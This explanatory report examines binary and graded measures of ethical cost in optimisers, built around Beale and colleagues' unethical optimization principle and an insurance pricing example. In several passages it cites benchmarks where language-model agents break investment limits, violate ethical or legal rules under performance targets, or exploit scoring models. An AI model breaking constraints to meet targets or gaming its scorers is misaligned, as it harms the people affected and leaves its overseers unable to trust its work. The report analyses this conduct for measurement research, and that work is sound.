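# Binary and graded models of ethical cost in formal analyses of optimisation

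## Choosing the best-paying strategy when ethical cost is left out

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. Route planners are optimisers, as is the software insurers use to find profitable prices. The rule that scores each option is the objective, and anything missing from the objective has no influence on the result. Researchers have studied formally what happens when the objective leaves out the cost of behaving badly. In the best-known analysis, *An unethical optimization principle* (2020), Beale, Battey and colleagues class every option as either ethical or unethical and calculate the chance that the highest-scoring option is unethical. They find that this chance is disproportionately high under mild conditions. A model with only two classes is called binary, while graded models give the ethical cost a size, a probability or a distribution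 over the people affected.

Readers can easily mistake a result from a binary model for one from a graded model. If a study finds that 30% of an optimiser's choices are unethical, readers may have learned a lot about how much harm those choices do, or almost nothing. They can't determine which from the percentage alone.

### An insurer looking for a pricing rule

Beale and colleagues illustrate their model with a motor insurer. The insurer has data on each applicant, such as age, address, type of car and name, and a pricing rule maps those data to a quote. Each rule is a strategy, and the set of rules that the software searches is the strategy space. Even a simple rule has many adjustable weights, so the space is far too large for anyone to read through. The software examines S strategies, estimates what each would earn and keeps the one with the highest estimate.

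Some rules in that space use the applicant's name. Beale and colleagues cite a UK newspaper report from early 2018 that several motor insurers quoted noticeably more for a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than for a "John Smith" whose other details were identical. MEND's *Car insurance more expensive for ‘Mohammed’ than for ‘John’* (2018) reports that the newspaper, The Sun, collected 60 quotes across ten cities through one price-comparison site and more through others. The widest gap in Insurance Times' *Investigation by The Sun finds Hotmail users pay higher premiums than Gmail* was for a 2007 Ford Focus in Leicester, for which Admiral quoted £1,333 to John Smith and £2,252 to Mohammed Ali. Marks & Spencer's bank, which also sold policies in the test, denied that names affect its premiums. Admiral's chief executive pointed to anti-fraud software that looks for inaccurate or implausibly changed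 details. A tester who enters one set of details under several names might well trigger such software, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about what ordinary customers paid.

Later evidence is milder. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, analysed 6.1 million motor policies. Premiums were higher in areas with more residents from minority ethnic backgrounds, but most of the difference was associated with higher claims costs. In Luton, the gap was almost £300 before adjustment and £28 after it, on a premium of £627, and this was one of the largest gaps that remained. Insurers had told the regulator that they neither collect ethnicity data nor use them in pricing. The analysis compared neighbourhoods, so it does not show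 what happens when only the name changes. The discriminating rule in what follows is best read as something a search could find, as no evidence here shows that insurers use it today.

*Ethics and AI*, from EPFL, the Swiss university where one of the four authors works, explains that deleting such rules before the search begins would be ideal but may be impossible, because nobody can specify all of them in advance. The Sun also found quotes that varied with the applicant's email provider. Whether a rule based on email provider is unfair depends on who uses which provider and why, which the formula alone does not show.

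### Apparent return, ethical cost and base return

The software maximises the apparent return, A. For the insurer, this is the estimated profit from a rule, adjusted for risk. The objective leaves out a strategy's ethical cost, C. In Beale and colleagues' model, C is the money the owner stands to lose through fines, compensation, boycotts or damage to the firm's reputation if customers, courts or regulators object. Beale and colleagues put the penalties on banks for misconduct at more than 276 billion dollars. They call a strategy unethical if C is above zero and ethical if C is zero.

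They relate these quantities to the true return, T, by the equation

T = A − C + Q,

where Q covers every other error in the forecast. Writing B for T − Q, the base return, turns this into

A = B + C.

The cost has a plus sign because the software counts what misconduct earns without subtracting the cost, so the score still includes that amount. If two rules have the same base return and one carries a hidden cost of £12, that rule scores £12 higher.

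Three invented pricing rules show the effect. The figures are pounds per policy per year.

| What the rule uses | Base return B | Ethical cost C | Apparent return A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage and claims record | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mileage, claims record and driving data from the car | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Mileage, claims record and first name | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The search compares only the last column, so it picks the rule that uses first names. With C subtracted, the driving-data rule would have won by 54 to 48, so the insurer can expect to end up £6 per policy worse off than it could have been. Nobody wrote discrimination into the objective. Leaving out an ethical cost doesn't always change the outcome. The first-name rule is £6 behind the best honest rule when C is subtracted, so leaving out an ethical cost of £5 would have raised its score only to 53, and it would have lost.

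The equation A = B + C has no consequences by itself, since any score can be split up this way. Beale and colleagues also assume that base returns are as good among unethical strategies as among ethical ones, and this assumption gives the unethical strategies their initial advantage. If rules that discriminate also tended to be less profitable in other respects, that advantage would shrink or vanish.

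C is a cost to the insurer, not to the drivers. If the first-name rule overcharges some drivers by £900 a year, they lose that money whether or not anybody notices, while C depends on the insurer's chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. A rule that never brings a penalty because its victims never find out has a C of zero and counts as ethical in this model, however much they lose. The preprint by Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), which has the same title, describes C as an expected cost. The published version treats every term in the equation as random, because fines and customers' reactions depend on events that nobody can know when the insurer adopts the rule.

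A target that omits a constraint can lead AI agents built on language models to similar results, although they do not rank a list of rules this way. In one test in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), agents managed an investment portfolio with a limit on position size. Given a return target and no pressure to break the limit, two of the eight models broke it in 92% and 94% of their actions. None of the eight complied when a user explicitly asked them to break the limit.

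### Averages and tails

The average cost of a set of choices is their total cost divided by the number of choices. An expected cost is also an average, taken over possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. An average gives little information about how the costs are spread. Ten choices that cost £5 each have the same average as ten choices of which one costs £50 and the rest cost nothing.

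The tail of a distribution consists of its rare, very large values. In a thin-tailed distribution, values become rarer extremely fast as they get larger. In the normal distribution, or bell curve, about one value in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average, and about one in 32,000 is more than four above it. In a fat-tailed distribution, values become rarer slowly. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of values above a level x falls as a power of x. If the power is 2, doubling the level always cuts the share to a quarter.

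A fat tail can make an average very hard to estimate, as it does for power cuts. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, measured the customer minutes lost in outages at five US utilities and found tails close to a Pareto distribution. At three of the five, the tail exponent was below 1. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, so the average of the recorded events never converges as more are added, because another huge event can always shift it. Real blackouts have some upper limit, so their average is finite. But even if that limit is one month without power for every customer, Ahmad and Dobson's figures imply that these three utilities would need between about 46,000 and 420,000 large events to estimate the average with a standard error of 10%. The busiest of the five utilities had around 134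 such events a year.

It is unclear whether ethical costs have such tails, but the bank penalties are at least lopsided. The 2019 preprint divides the 276 billion dollars among eleven types of misconduct. The second-largest type, the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, accounts for 62 billion, so the two largest types must make up at least 45% of the total. Eleven numbers are far too few to establish a power law, but they suggest that an average penalty would be a poor guide to the worst ones.

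When Beale and colleagues write about fat tails, they mean the tail of the returns, A, which affects which strategy the search selects. How bad that strategy can be depends on the tail of the costs, C. Since A contains C, a fat tail in C will normally appear in A too. But a fat tail in A does not imply one in C, because it may arise merely from a few honest strategies that are extraordinarily profitable.

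### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows, for each level of cost, the share of choices whose cost is above that level. It starts on the left at the share of choices with any cost and falls in steps to zero at the highest cost. Insurers use such curves when they estimate losses from natural disasters, as Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes, and they report an annual average loss alongside them.

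Suppose the insurer runs its search separately for ten kinds of policy and ends up with ten rules. Seven have no ethical cost, and the other three have ethical costs of £2, £10 and £40 per policy.

| Range of cost | Share of choices above it | Width of the range | Area (share × width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 to £2 | 30% | £2 | £0.60 |
| £2 to £10 | 20% | £8 | £1.60 |
| £10 to £40 | 10% | £30 | £3.00 |
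| £40 and beyond | 0% | no limit | £0.00 |

The areas add up to £5.20, which is also the average cost of the ten choices (£52 divided by ten). The two are always equal, because slicing the area under the curve horizontally gives one strip per choice, a tenth of the full height and as long as that choice's cost. Adding up the strips is therefore the same as adding up the costs and dividing by ten. Ahmad and Dobson prove the general result by the same slicing. Their example has three outages of 10, 20 and 40 minutes per customer. Their curve counts outages instead of giving shares, so the area under it is the total, 70.

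A binary label counts a strategy as unethical if its cost is above a threshold, τ. The share of unethical choices is then the height of the exceedance curve at τ. Beale and colleagues set τ at zero, which gives 30% in the table. For the same ten rules, a threshold of £5 would give 20%, and a threshold of £20 would give 10%. An earlier study of power cuts, *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024), explicitly defines the probability of a "large cost" event as the height of the curve at one chosen cost. For its data, that height is 0.010.

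A second insurer might also have three unethical rules out of ten, each with an ethical cost of £1. Its share of unethical rules is again 30%, but its average ethical cost across all ten rules is 30 pence, about a seventeenth of the first insurer's. The two insurers' curves start at the same height, but the first insurer's extends forty times as far to the right.

Many current studies of AI agents publish only the share of runs with a violation. Ling and colleagues report violation rates between 8.5% and 40.6% across their whole benchmark, depending on the model, and this measure counts a wage just below the legal minimum the same as a wage far below it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) provide more information in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave twelve language models tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical,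 legal or safety rules, and a panel of other models scored each run for severity from 0 to 5. The paper reports both the share of runs that scored 3 or more, which is one point on the exceedance curve, and the average score, which is the area under it.

The threshold rate and the average severity can rank models in opposite order. GPT-5.5 reached the threshold in 21.2% of its runs, with an average severity of 0.71, while Llama-4-Maverick reached it in 16.2%, with an average of 1.68. GPT-5.5's 17 runs that reached the threshold account for at least 51 of its total of about 57 points, so its other 63 runs added at most about 6. Llama-4-Maverick's 12 such runs account for at most 60 of its roughly 124 points, so more than half of its total came from runs below the threshold, the range that the scoring guide reserves for safe, self-corrected or negligent behaviour. Which model did more harm depends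 on how many negligent runs are as bad as one deliberate violation. Averaging fixes that number by treating a score of 4 as exactly twice as bad as a score of 2, an assumption that isn't needed when costs are measured in pounds.

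## The binary model: every strategy is ethical or unethical

Beale and colleagues set out to predict the share of choices with any ethical cost at all, which is the left-hand end of the exceedance curve. The ethical cost C can be any amount from zero upwards, but they keep only whether it is above zero, and call the unethical strategies Red and the ethical ones Green. A rule that risks a £1 complaint and a rule that risks a £40 fine are therefore both Red. They mention that one could study "shades of red" instead, but they don't develop the idea.

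### Odds before and after the search

The proportion of the strategy space that is Red is η (eta). The probability that the strategy with the highest apparent return is Red is p_U. If the search were blind to everything that distinguishes Red from Green, p_U would equal η. Beale and colleagues measure the gap between the two with the unethical odds ratio, Υ (upsilon):

Υ = [p_U / (1 − p_U)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

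The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If η is 5%, the odds that a randomly picked strategy is Red are 1 to 19. With an Υ of 10, the odds become 10 to 19, so p_U is 10/29, or about 35%. If η is only 1%, the same Υ gives a p_U of about 9%. A large Υ therefore doesn't make an unethical choice likely if few strategies are unethical.

η depends on how one weights the strategies, and an infinite space of pricing rules has no single natural weighting. Software that tries small weights for each variable may come across discriminating rules at a different rate from software that also tries large ones. It is safest to read η as the share of Red strategies among those that a particular search would come across.

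Two further numbers describe the advantage of Red strategies. Δ (delta) is the amount by which their average apparent return exceeds the Green average. γ (gamma) measures the extra spread. The standard deviation of Red returns is 1 + γ times that of Green returns, so γ = 0.2 means a spread 20% wider. Both differences follow from A = B + C if base returns have the same distribution in the two groups. Δ is then the mean hidden cost, C, among Red strategies. The spread is wider because C varies among Red strategies but is always zero for Green ones. (A strong negative correlation between B and C could cancel this, but Beale and colleagues assume there isn't one.) For their calculations, they make the more specific assumption that multiplying Green returns by 1 + γ and adding Δ gives exactly the distribution of Red returns.

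### Counting the strategies above a high score

Beale and colleagues derive their results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A simple count gives the same limits.

Take a high score x, and let G(x) be the share of Green strategies that score above it. Undoing the shift and the stretch shows that the share of Red strategies above x is G((x − Δ)/(1 + γ)). A search that examines S strategies can expect to find ηS times the Red share above x, and (1 − η)S times the Green share. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a strategy from above x is Red. Dividing those odds by η/(1 − η), the odds for a random strategy, leaves

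tail ratio = G((x − Δ)/(1 + γ)) / G(x).

S has cancelled out, but it still affects Υ because a larger search has a higher winning score. How Υ changes as S grows therefore depends on how the tail ratio changes as x grows. If the ratio tends to a constant, Red and Green scores above x have the same distribution. The top strategy is then as likely to be Red as any other strategy above x, and Υ tends to that constant. If the ratio grows without limit, so does Υ.

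For normally distributed returns it grows without limit. The table measures x from the Green average, in Green standard deviations.

| Score x | Green strategies above x | Tail ratio if Δ = 0.5, γ = 0 | If Δ = 0, γ = 0.2 | If Δ = 0.5, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 56 |

In every column, p_U tends to 1 as the search gets larger, however small η is and however slight the Red advantage. Extra spread eventually matters more than a higher average. The two have equal effects at three standard deviations, and at four the effect of extra spread is much larger.

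Beale and colleagues give two inconsistent descriptions of how fast Υ grows. They say in one place that it grows roughly as log S, and in another that log Υ eventually becomes linear in log S, which would make Υ a power of S. The tail ratio supports the power law if γ is positive. Apart from slowly changing factors, the exponent is (1 + γ)² − 1, or 0.44 for γ = 0.2. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) also arrive at a power law in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, in their case for a method where a language model writes N answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. They treat this as a race between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one, which is mathematically the same as the race between Red and Green.

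Pareto returns behave differently. If the share of Green strategies above x is x to the power −ν, the tail ratio is

(1 + γ)^ν × (x / (x − Δ))^ν.

The second factor tends to 1 as x grows, so Υ tends to (1 + γ)^ν. Δ drops out because adding a fixed amount hardly matters once the winning scores are enormous, while multiplying by 1 + γ matters equally at every score. For ν = 7, the limit of Υ is about 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and about 17 if γ is 0.5. With an η of 5%, p_U would then settle no higher than about 7% in the first case and 47% in the second, however many strategies the software examined. A smaller ν means a fatter tail and a lower limit. With γ still at 0.5, a ν of 2 gives a limit of only 2.25, because very high base returns are then common enough for Green strategies to reach the top unaided.

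In this result, "fat-tailed" refers only to distributions whose tails fall like a power of x. Only these tails keep p_U below 1 when the Red spread is wider. Many people would also call the log-normal distribution fat-tailed, but any positive γ sends p_U to 1 for both log-normal and exponential returns. For exponential returns, a shift alone gives Υ a finite limit of e^Δ. If returns have a fixed upper limit, any Red advantage is eventually decisive, since some Red strategies can score higher than any Green one.

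### What happens with 10,000 strategies

Real searches are finite, so Beale and colleagues also give an exact formula for finite S, with a short program that evaluates it. They tested their methods in simulations of 10,000 strategies, of which 1,000 were Red, so η was 10%. In each run they drew all the returns from one distribution, stretched and shifted the Red ones, and noted whether the highest return was Red. They did this 10,000 times for every setting. They used the normal distribution and two Student t distributions, which are bell-shaped but have Pareto-like tails. The tail index ν of a Student t distribution is its number of degrees of freedom. One of the two had 4 and the other had 12, so the first had much fatter tails.

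| Red advantage | p_U, normal returns | p_U, Student t, 12 degrees of freedom | p_U, Student t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| γ = 0.2 | 54.0% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% | 20.7% |

With normal returns and both advantages, the odds of an unethical choice are about 59 times those for a random pick. The last column shows a lower risk, partly because of the units. Beale and colleagues added the same 0.5 to every Red return, which is half a standard deviation for the normal distribution but only about a third of one for the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

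The middle column shows that the limits can be misleading for a search of realistic size. For Δ = 0.5 alone, Υ tends to 1, so p_U must eventually fall back to 10%, but at 10,000 strategies it is still twice that. For γ = 0.2 alone, the limit is just under 50%, but p_U has only reached 33.7%. With 4 degrees of freedom, p_U approaches its limit much faster. The article gives the limit for γ = 0.2 in that case as about 0.15, but its formula gives 0.19, which is closer to the simulated 17.9%.

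The limits also keep η fixed while S grows. If only one strategy in a million is Red, a search through 10,000 strategies has at most a 1% chance of finding one, so p_U can't exceed 1% whatever Δ and γ are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-N sampling, whose chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the underlying model produces it and on the number of draws.

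### Estimating η from the top of the ranking

To estimate η without inspecting every strategy, Beale and colleagues suggest taking a large sample, ranking it by apparent return and having people inspect only the top k. If p̂ is the share of those that turn out to be Red, rearranging the definition of Υ gives the estimate

η̂ = p̂ / [(1 − p̂)Υ + p̂].

Suppose that inspectors find 60 Red rules among the top 200, so p̂ is 30%. The estimate of η is then about 4% if Υ is 10, and 12.5% if Υ is 3. The insurer therefore needs a good estimate of Υ, which depends on Δ, γ and the shape of the tail, and estimating those takes further inspection.

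A less obvious problem with the formula is that Υ describes the single best strategy, whereas p̂ describes the top k, and with thin tails the proportion of Red strategies can differ greatly between the two. In the simulation with normal returns and both advantages, the best strategy was Red in 86.8% of runs, but on average only 38.6% of the top 200 were. Using 38.6% in the formula with the best strategy's Υ of 59 gives an η of about 1%, but the true value is 10%. The estimate is too low because the tail ratio for normal returns keeps rising with score, so strategies a little below the top are much less likely to be Red. For the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the tail ratio is nearly constant at high scores and the same calculation gives 11%, so the formula works best where the optimiser is least likely to pick Red.

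Beale and colleagues also tried a more careful way to estimate p_U. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high cut-off, to the Red and Green returns in the top 200 and extrapolated to the best strategy. In the normal case with both advantages, the average estimate was 90.3%, close to the true 86.8%, although individual estimates could vary a lot. A test for any difference between the two colours found one in about 90% of those runs. With 4 degrees of freedom, it found one in about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

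They warn against putting much faith in the precision of such estimates, given "so many imponderables". They consider it perhaps more important that inspecting the top k strategies finds examples of unethical ones, specifically those the firm is most likely to adopt. Finding examples doesn't require a value for Υ, and it seems more dependable than estimation.

### Are base returns equal?

Beale and colleagues call their set-up "deliberately oversimplified". Their premise that base returns have the same distribution for Red and Green strategies is stronger than it looks. Since the base return B is A minus C, its average can be the same in both groups only if misconduct on average earns exactly as much as it later costs.

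The insurer's first-name rule has an apparent return (A) of £60, an ethical cost (C) of £12 and a base return (B) of £48. Suppose the government doubles the fine, so that C rises to £24. The software doesn't account for fines, so A stays at £60 and B falls to £36, while the search and p_U don't change. Δ therefore measures the extra profit that Red strategies appear to make, and it equals their average ethical cost only if the penalties happen to match that profit. Weak enforcement can make the costs much smaller than Δ, and harsh enforcement can make them much larger. The results about p_U still hold, since they use only Δ and γ, but estimating average severity from Δ requires evidence about the penalties themselves.

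Red strategies may also be worse in other respects, in which case Δ could be negative. Yano and colleagues show that for normal scores, the group with the wider spread still wins in the limit, but a lower average can greatly increase the number of draws this takes. In this report's notation, their rough formula for the number of draws at which the wider group catches up is exp(Δ²/2γ²). With γ = 0.2, Red strategies make up a disadvantage of half a standard deviation after about 23 draws, but a disadvantage of one full standard deviation takes about 270,000. The formula ignores group sizes, and a small η increases the number of draws needed. If Green strategies have the wider spread, p_U tends to zero instead.

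Scoring models for AI answers provide some evidence that bad options don't always start with an advantage, if incorrect answers are treated as Red strategies. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score, while incorrect ones often had the larger variance, which corresponds to a negative Δ and a positive γ. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of a task and a scoring model. Incorrect answers were over-represented in the top eighth of scores in only six of them, all on a set of programming problems. That study had only 32 answers per question, so incorrect answers could still be over-represented in larger searches. The comparison with pricing is also loose, because developers train these scoring models to mark down incorrect answers, whereas an estimate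 of profit doesn't mark down discrimination.

### Similar strategies have similar returns

The derivation treats the S strategies as independent draws. Pricing rules aren't independent, since a rule that gives mileage 1% more weight will earn nearly the same as the original. Beale and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest working out how many independent strategies a search effectively contains. In their example, they took 1,001 independent normal values, spaced one unit apart, and joined them with straight lines. Evaluating this function every tenth of a unit gives about 10,000 returns, but very high values are unrelated once they are one or two units apart, so the search has only some 500 to 1,000 independent strategies. For normal returns, using this effective number as S instead of the full count lowers p_U.

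The effective number of strategies does not account for resemblance between Red and Green ones. Beale and colleagues argue that η is unlikely to vanish in a large space, remarking that one could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it more profitable but unethical. Suppose that every Green rule has a Red twin with the same base return and an extra £5 of apparent profit. The winner is then always Red, even if the search examines a single pair, because the best Green rule earns less than its twin. If the draws are instead independent and Red has an advantage of half a standard deviation, a search through one Red and one Green rule picks the Red one only 64% of the time. Software that improves a rule by small steps could also move straight from a Green rule to its twin. Similarity can therefore make an unethical choice less likely or much more likely, depending on which strategies resemble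 each other.

### Is a shift and a stretch the right description?

If returns are normal, the assumption about Red returns can't be exactly true when Red and Green strategies have equal base returns. Adding a positive cost can only raise a score, so the share of strategies below any given level should be smaller for Red than for Green. At the lowest levels, a wider Red spread makes that share larger instead. With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, this contradiction affects only scores more than 2.5 standard deviations below the Green average, and the winner never comes from there. With Δ = 0, it affects the whole lower half. The average hidden cost also can't be zero if every Red strategy has a positive cost, so the simulation rows with γ alone describe Red strategies whose base returns are worse than the Green ones.

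The assumption matters much more for fat tails. Υ tends to (1 + γ)^ν if Red returns are 1 + γ times as large all the way up the tail, as they are when the hidden cost grows in proportion to the base return. If C instead has an upper limit and is unrelated to B, Red returns still have a larger standard deviation, but far up the tail the cost is negligible next to the base return. Gui and colleagues prove that when a bounded quantity is added to an independent error with a Pareto-like tail, extremely high totals carry no information about the bounded quantity. If the ethical cost is the bounded quantity and the base return is the error, p_U falls back to η and Υ tends to 1, whereas the formula of Beale and colleagues would give 3.6 for ν = 7 and costs that widen the spread by 20%.

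Penalties may well grow with the profit from misconduct, which would support the formula. But γ alone can't settle this, because the same increase in standard deviation is compatible with both limits. The lower limit also offers little reassurance in a search of ordinary size. In simulations with Student t errors, Gui and colleagues found that the high scorers had begun to get worse by 512 draws with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but saw no sign of this with 30.

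Beale and colleagues themselves note another exception, which arises when Red and Green returns have different tail indices. The group with the fatter tail then wins with a probability that tends to 1. This weakens their advice to sample the strategy space and check whether the returns as a whole have a fat tail, because that tail could come entirely from the Red strategies, in which case the owner should worry most, or entirely from the Green ones. Gui and colleagues tested a similar check on real answers. The spread of the highest scores, regardless of which answers were correct, was no better than chance at predicting where a smaller N would help. A measure that used the correct answers among the high scorers predicted it almost perfectly.

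### A penalty to the owner is not harm to others

All these results concern strategies that might cost their owner money. *An ethical eye on AI*, the University of Warwick's July 2020 press release for the article, describes unethical strategies as incurring a "moral cost" as well as a potential economic penalty. Only the economic penalty appears in the model, so overcharging that nobody ever detects counts as Green. Conversely, a rule that harms nobody can be Red, for example if customers would boycott an insurer for covering people with criminal records.

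This makes p_U a poor guide to whether conduct has improved. If a regulator closed its investigations unit and there was no threat of any other penalty, many Red rules would turn Green. Both η and p_U would fall, even though drivers would pay the same premiums. Better investigators would raise both, and the insurer would seem less ethical although its quotes had not changed.

A threshold of zero is also a problem, because almost any pricing rule carries some small risk of a complaint or a lawsuit. On a strict reading, almost every rule then has a positive expected cost and η is close to 100%, so the search can hardly make things worse. A threshold of, say, £5 would avoid this, but some Green strategies would then have hidden costs as well, and Δ would at best be the difference between two average costs. Treating C as random while keeping Red as a fixed set of strategies adds an ambiguity.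 If C were the penalty actually incurred, the same rule would be Red or Green depending on whether somebody sued. Reading C as an expected cost avoids this.

The definition gives an owner who cares only about profit a reason to take notice, and it doesn't require agreement on a theory of ethics. The tail ratio would work just as well if one called a strategy Red when it harms somebody, using the Δ and γ for that grouping, but there would be no built-in reason to expect Red strategies to have an advantage. When C is the owner's own cost, A = B + C and equal base returns guarantee that Red strategies score higher on average. Harm to other people isn't a term in that equation, so one would need separate evidence that harmful strategies look more profitable. This is easy to show for overcharging, since every extra pound a driver pays is revenue for the insurer, but the harm done by giving some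 applicants a confusing form may bring the insurer nothing.

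## What a fraction of unethical choices counts

A figure such as "30% unethical" can mean the share of available strategies that are unethical (η), the chance that the one strategy an optimiser picks is unethical (p_U), or the share of unethical decisions among many that an optimiser or AI agent has already made. Studies of agents usually call this last share the violation rate. The binary model predicts p_U from η, whereas benchmarks for AI agents measure violation rates.

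### One search or many

In the earlier example, η is 5% and Υ is 10, so p_U is about 35%. If the insurer searches once and uses the winning rule for 100,000 quotes, either all of them come from an unethical rule or none do, and 35% is right only as an average over many insurers in the same position. If the insurer runs an independent search every day for a year, it can expect about 126 unethical winners out of 365, and the violation rate will be close to p_U. But daily searches on nearly the same data aren't independent. They will tend to find the same winner, so even a year of them may give a rate near zero or near 100%.

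A violation rate also averages over different kinds of decision. Li and colleagues included two tasks in which an agent checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and reported the result. Across all models, agents preparing a journal submission misbehaved in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents preparing a grant renewal. A benchmark split equally between these two tasks would give a rate of about 36%, which is far from the rate for either task.

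Li and colleagues ran each prompt only once. A rate of 20% could therefore come from a fifth of the tasks going wrong every time, or from every task going wrong one time in five. A firm that has an agent repeat a single task thousands of times would need to know which is the case. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its rates as failure rates in real use.

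### Listing one strategy ten times

η depends on what counts as one strategy. Take a list of 100 pricing rules, five of them unethical, and software that compares all 100. One of the unethical rules uses first names. A programmer now replaces it with ten versions whose weights differ only in the sixth decimal place and which earn practically the same. The list has grown to 109 rules, 14 of them unethical, so η has risen from 5% to 12.8%. But p_U is the same as before, because one of the ten versions wins exactly when the original would have won.

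| List | Unethical rules | η | p_U | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule once | 5 of 100 | 5% | 34.5% | 10 |
| First-name rule in ten versions | 14 of 109 | 12.8% | 34.5% | 3.6 |
| Every ethical rule in ten versions | 5 of 955 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 100 |

The insurer faces the same risk in all three rows, yet Υ ranges from 3.6 to 100. Beale and colleagues don't say how to weight the strategies, and values of Υ from studies with different weightings aren't comparable. p_U is constant in the table only because the software goes through the whole list. If it sampled rules at random, it would pick the first-name rule more often once there were ten versions of it, and p_U would rise too.

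Violation rates have a similar weakness, since they depend on the mix of test cases. In the benchmark of economic tasks by Ling and colleagues, GLM-5 has the lowest overall rate, 8.5%, and GPT-5.4 is second with 10.7%. GLM-5 does worse on privacy, at 41.7% against GPT-5.4's 33.0%, but only 12% of the cases concern privacy. If half of them did, and the other half were split equally among rule-breaking, deception and discrimination, GLM-5's overall rate would be about 22.5% and GPT-5.4's about 19.6%. An overall rate can also hide the category that matters to a particular user. An employer who wants an agent to propose salaries would learn more from the discrimination rates, which range from 0% for GLM-5 to 57% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

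Ling and colleagues divide violations by the number of actions an agent took, and leave out cases in which it took none. An agent that acts in 50 of 100 cases and breaks a rule in 10 of those 50 has a rate of 20%. Dividing by all 100 cases would give 10%, and would treat doing nothing as good conduct. They report inaction separately, as abstention rather than safety, which seems right for an agent whose job is to pay wages or execute trades.

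*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports at least one violation in 918 of 2,304 answered runs, or 40%. A run with five violations counts the same as a run with one. The rate excludes unanswered runs, so an agent could lower its rate by declining the tasks it would handle worst. The 40% is also an average over models that behave very differently. The four best, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had violations in 22 to 24% of their runs, and the four worst had them in more than half. Testing more models like the worst four would raise the average even if no agent behaved differently.

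### Where to put the threshold

Suppose that of 1,000 strategies, 900 have no ethical cost, 90 cost £1, nine cost £10 and one costs £1,000. A strategy picked at random costs £1.18 on average. With the threshold at zero, η is 10%.

If the cost of every strategy rises by a tenth of a penny, to allow for the small chance that a customer will sue whatever the rule, the average cost of a random pick rises from £1.18 to £1.181, but η jumps from 10% to 100%. p_U is also 100%, whatever the optimiser picks. Υ is undefined, because the odds of an event with 100% probability involve dividing by zero.

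Υ is hardly more useful if η is just below 100%. Suppose only one strategy avoids the extra tenth of a penny, and the optimiser picks it half the time. The odds of an unethical choice are then 1 to 1, compared with 999 to 1 for a random pick, so Υ is about 0.001. The optimiser appears extraordinarily ethical, even if its other picks include the £1,000 strategy.

A threshold above zero avoids this, but somebody has to choose the amount, and that choice can determine which of two optimisers looks worse.

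### Two optimisers that Υ ranks the wrong way round

Two optimisers search the original 1,000 strategies, again without the tenth of a penny. Optimiser P picks a £1 strategy half the time, and optimiser Q picks the £1,000 strategy 1% of the time. Otherwise, both pick strategies that cost nothing.

| | Random pick | Optimiser P | Optimiser Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unethical choice | 10% | 50% | 1% |
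| Υ | 1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Average cost of an unethical choice | £11.80 | £1 | £1,000 |
| Average cost of all choices | £1.18 | £0.50 | £10 |

Judged by Υ, P is a serious problem and Q is a great improvement on picking at random, but P's average cost is less than half that of a random pick, and Q's is more than eight times that of a random pick. The average cost of all choices equals the chance of an unethical choice multiplied by the average cost of an unethical choice. Υ depends only on the chance, while the average cost of an unethical choice differs by a factor of a thousand between P and Q.

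Both optimisers are plausible. P could be a search from which compliance staff have removed the ten unethical strategies that cost £10 or more. The remaining 90 unethical strategies, which cost £1 each, keep a small hidden advantage, enough to win half the time if base returns are close together. Q could be a search from which the staff have removed the 99 cheaper unethical strategies, perhaps because they were familiar with them, but missed the expensive one. If Q then examines nine of the remaining 901 strategies at random, it finds the £1,000 strategy 1% of the time, and the hidden £1,000 in the apparent return makes that strategy almost certain to win. Q's compliance staff have removed nearly ten times as many unethical strategies as P's, but the firm's average cost is twenty times as high.

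Raising the threshold reverses the ranking. If only costs above £5 count as unethical, η is 1%, Q's Υ is 1 and P's is zero. If only costs above £100 count, η is 0.1% and Q's Υ is about 10, while P's is still zero.

The ranking can flip because the two exceedance curves cross. P's curve starts at 50% and drops to zero at £1, while Q's starts at 1% but extends to £1,000. If one optimiser's curve were never below the other's, no threshold could reverse their order. Using the average cost couldn't reverse it either, because the average is the area under the curve.

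Real data don't always contain such crossings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight language models under fifteen combinations of the two cut-offs that determine whether an answer counts as misaligned. It finds that the models' order is stable, but cautions that a stable order can hide large changes in the size of the effects. A regulator could use almost any of the fifteen combinations to identify the worst model, but would have to choose more carefully to measure how much worse it is.

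### A lower rate with a higher average severity

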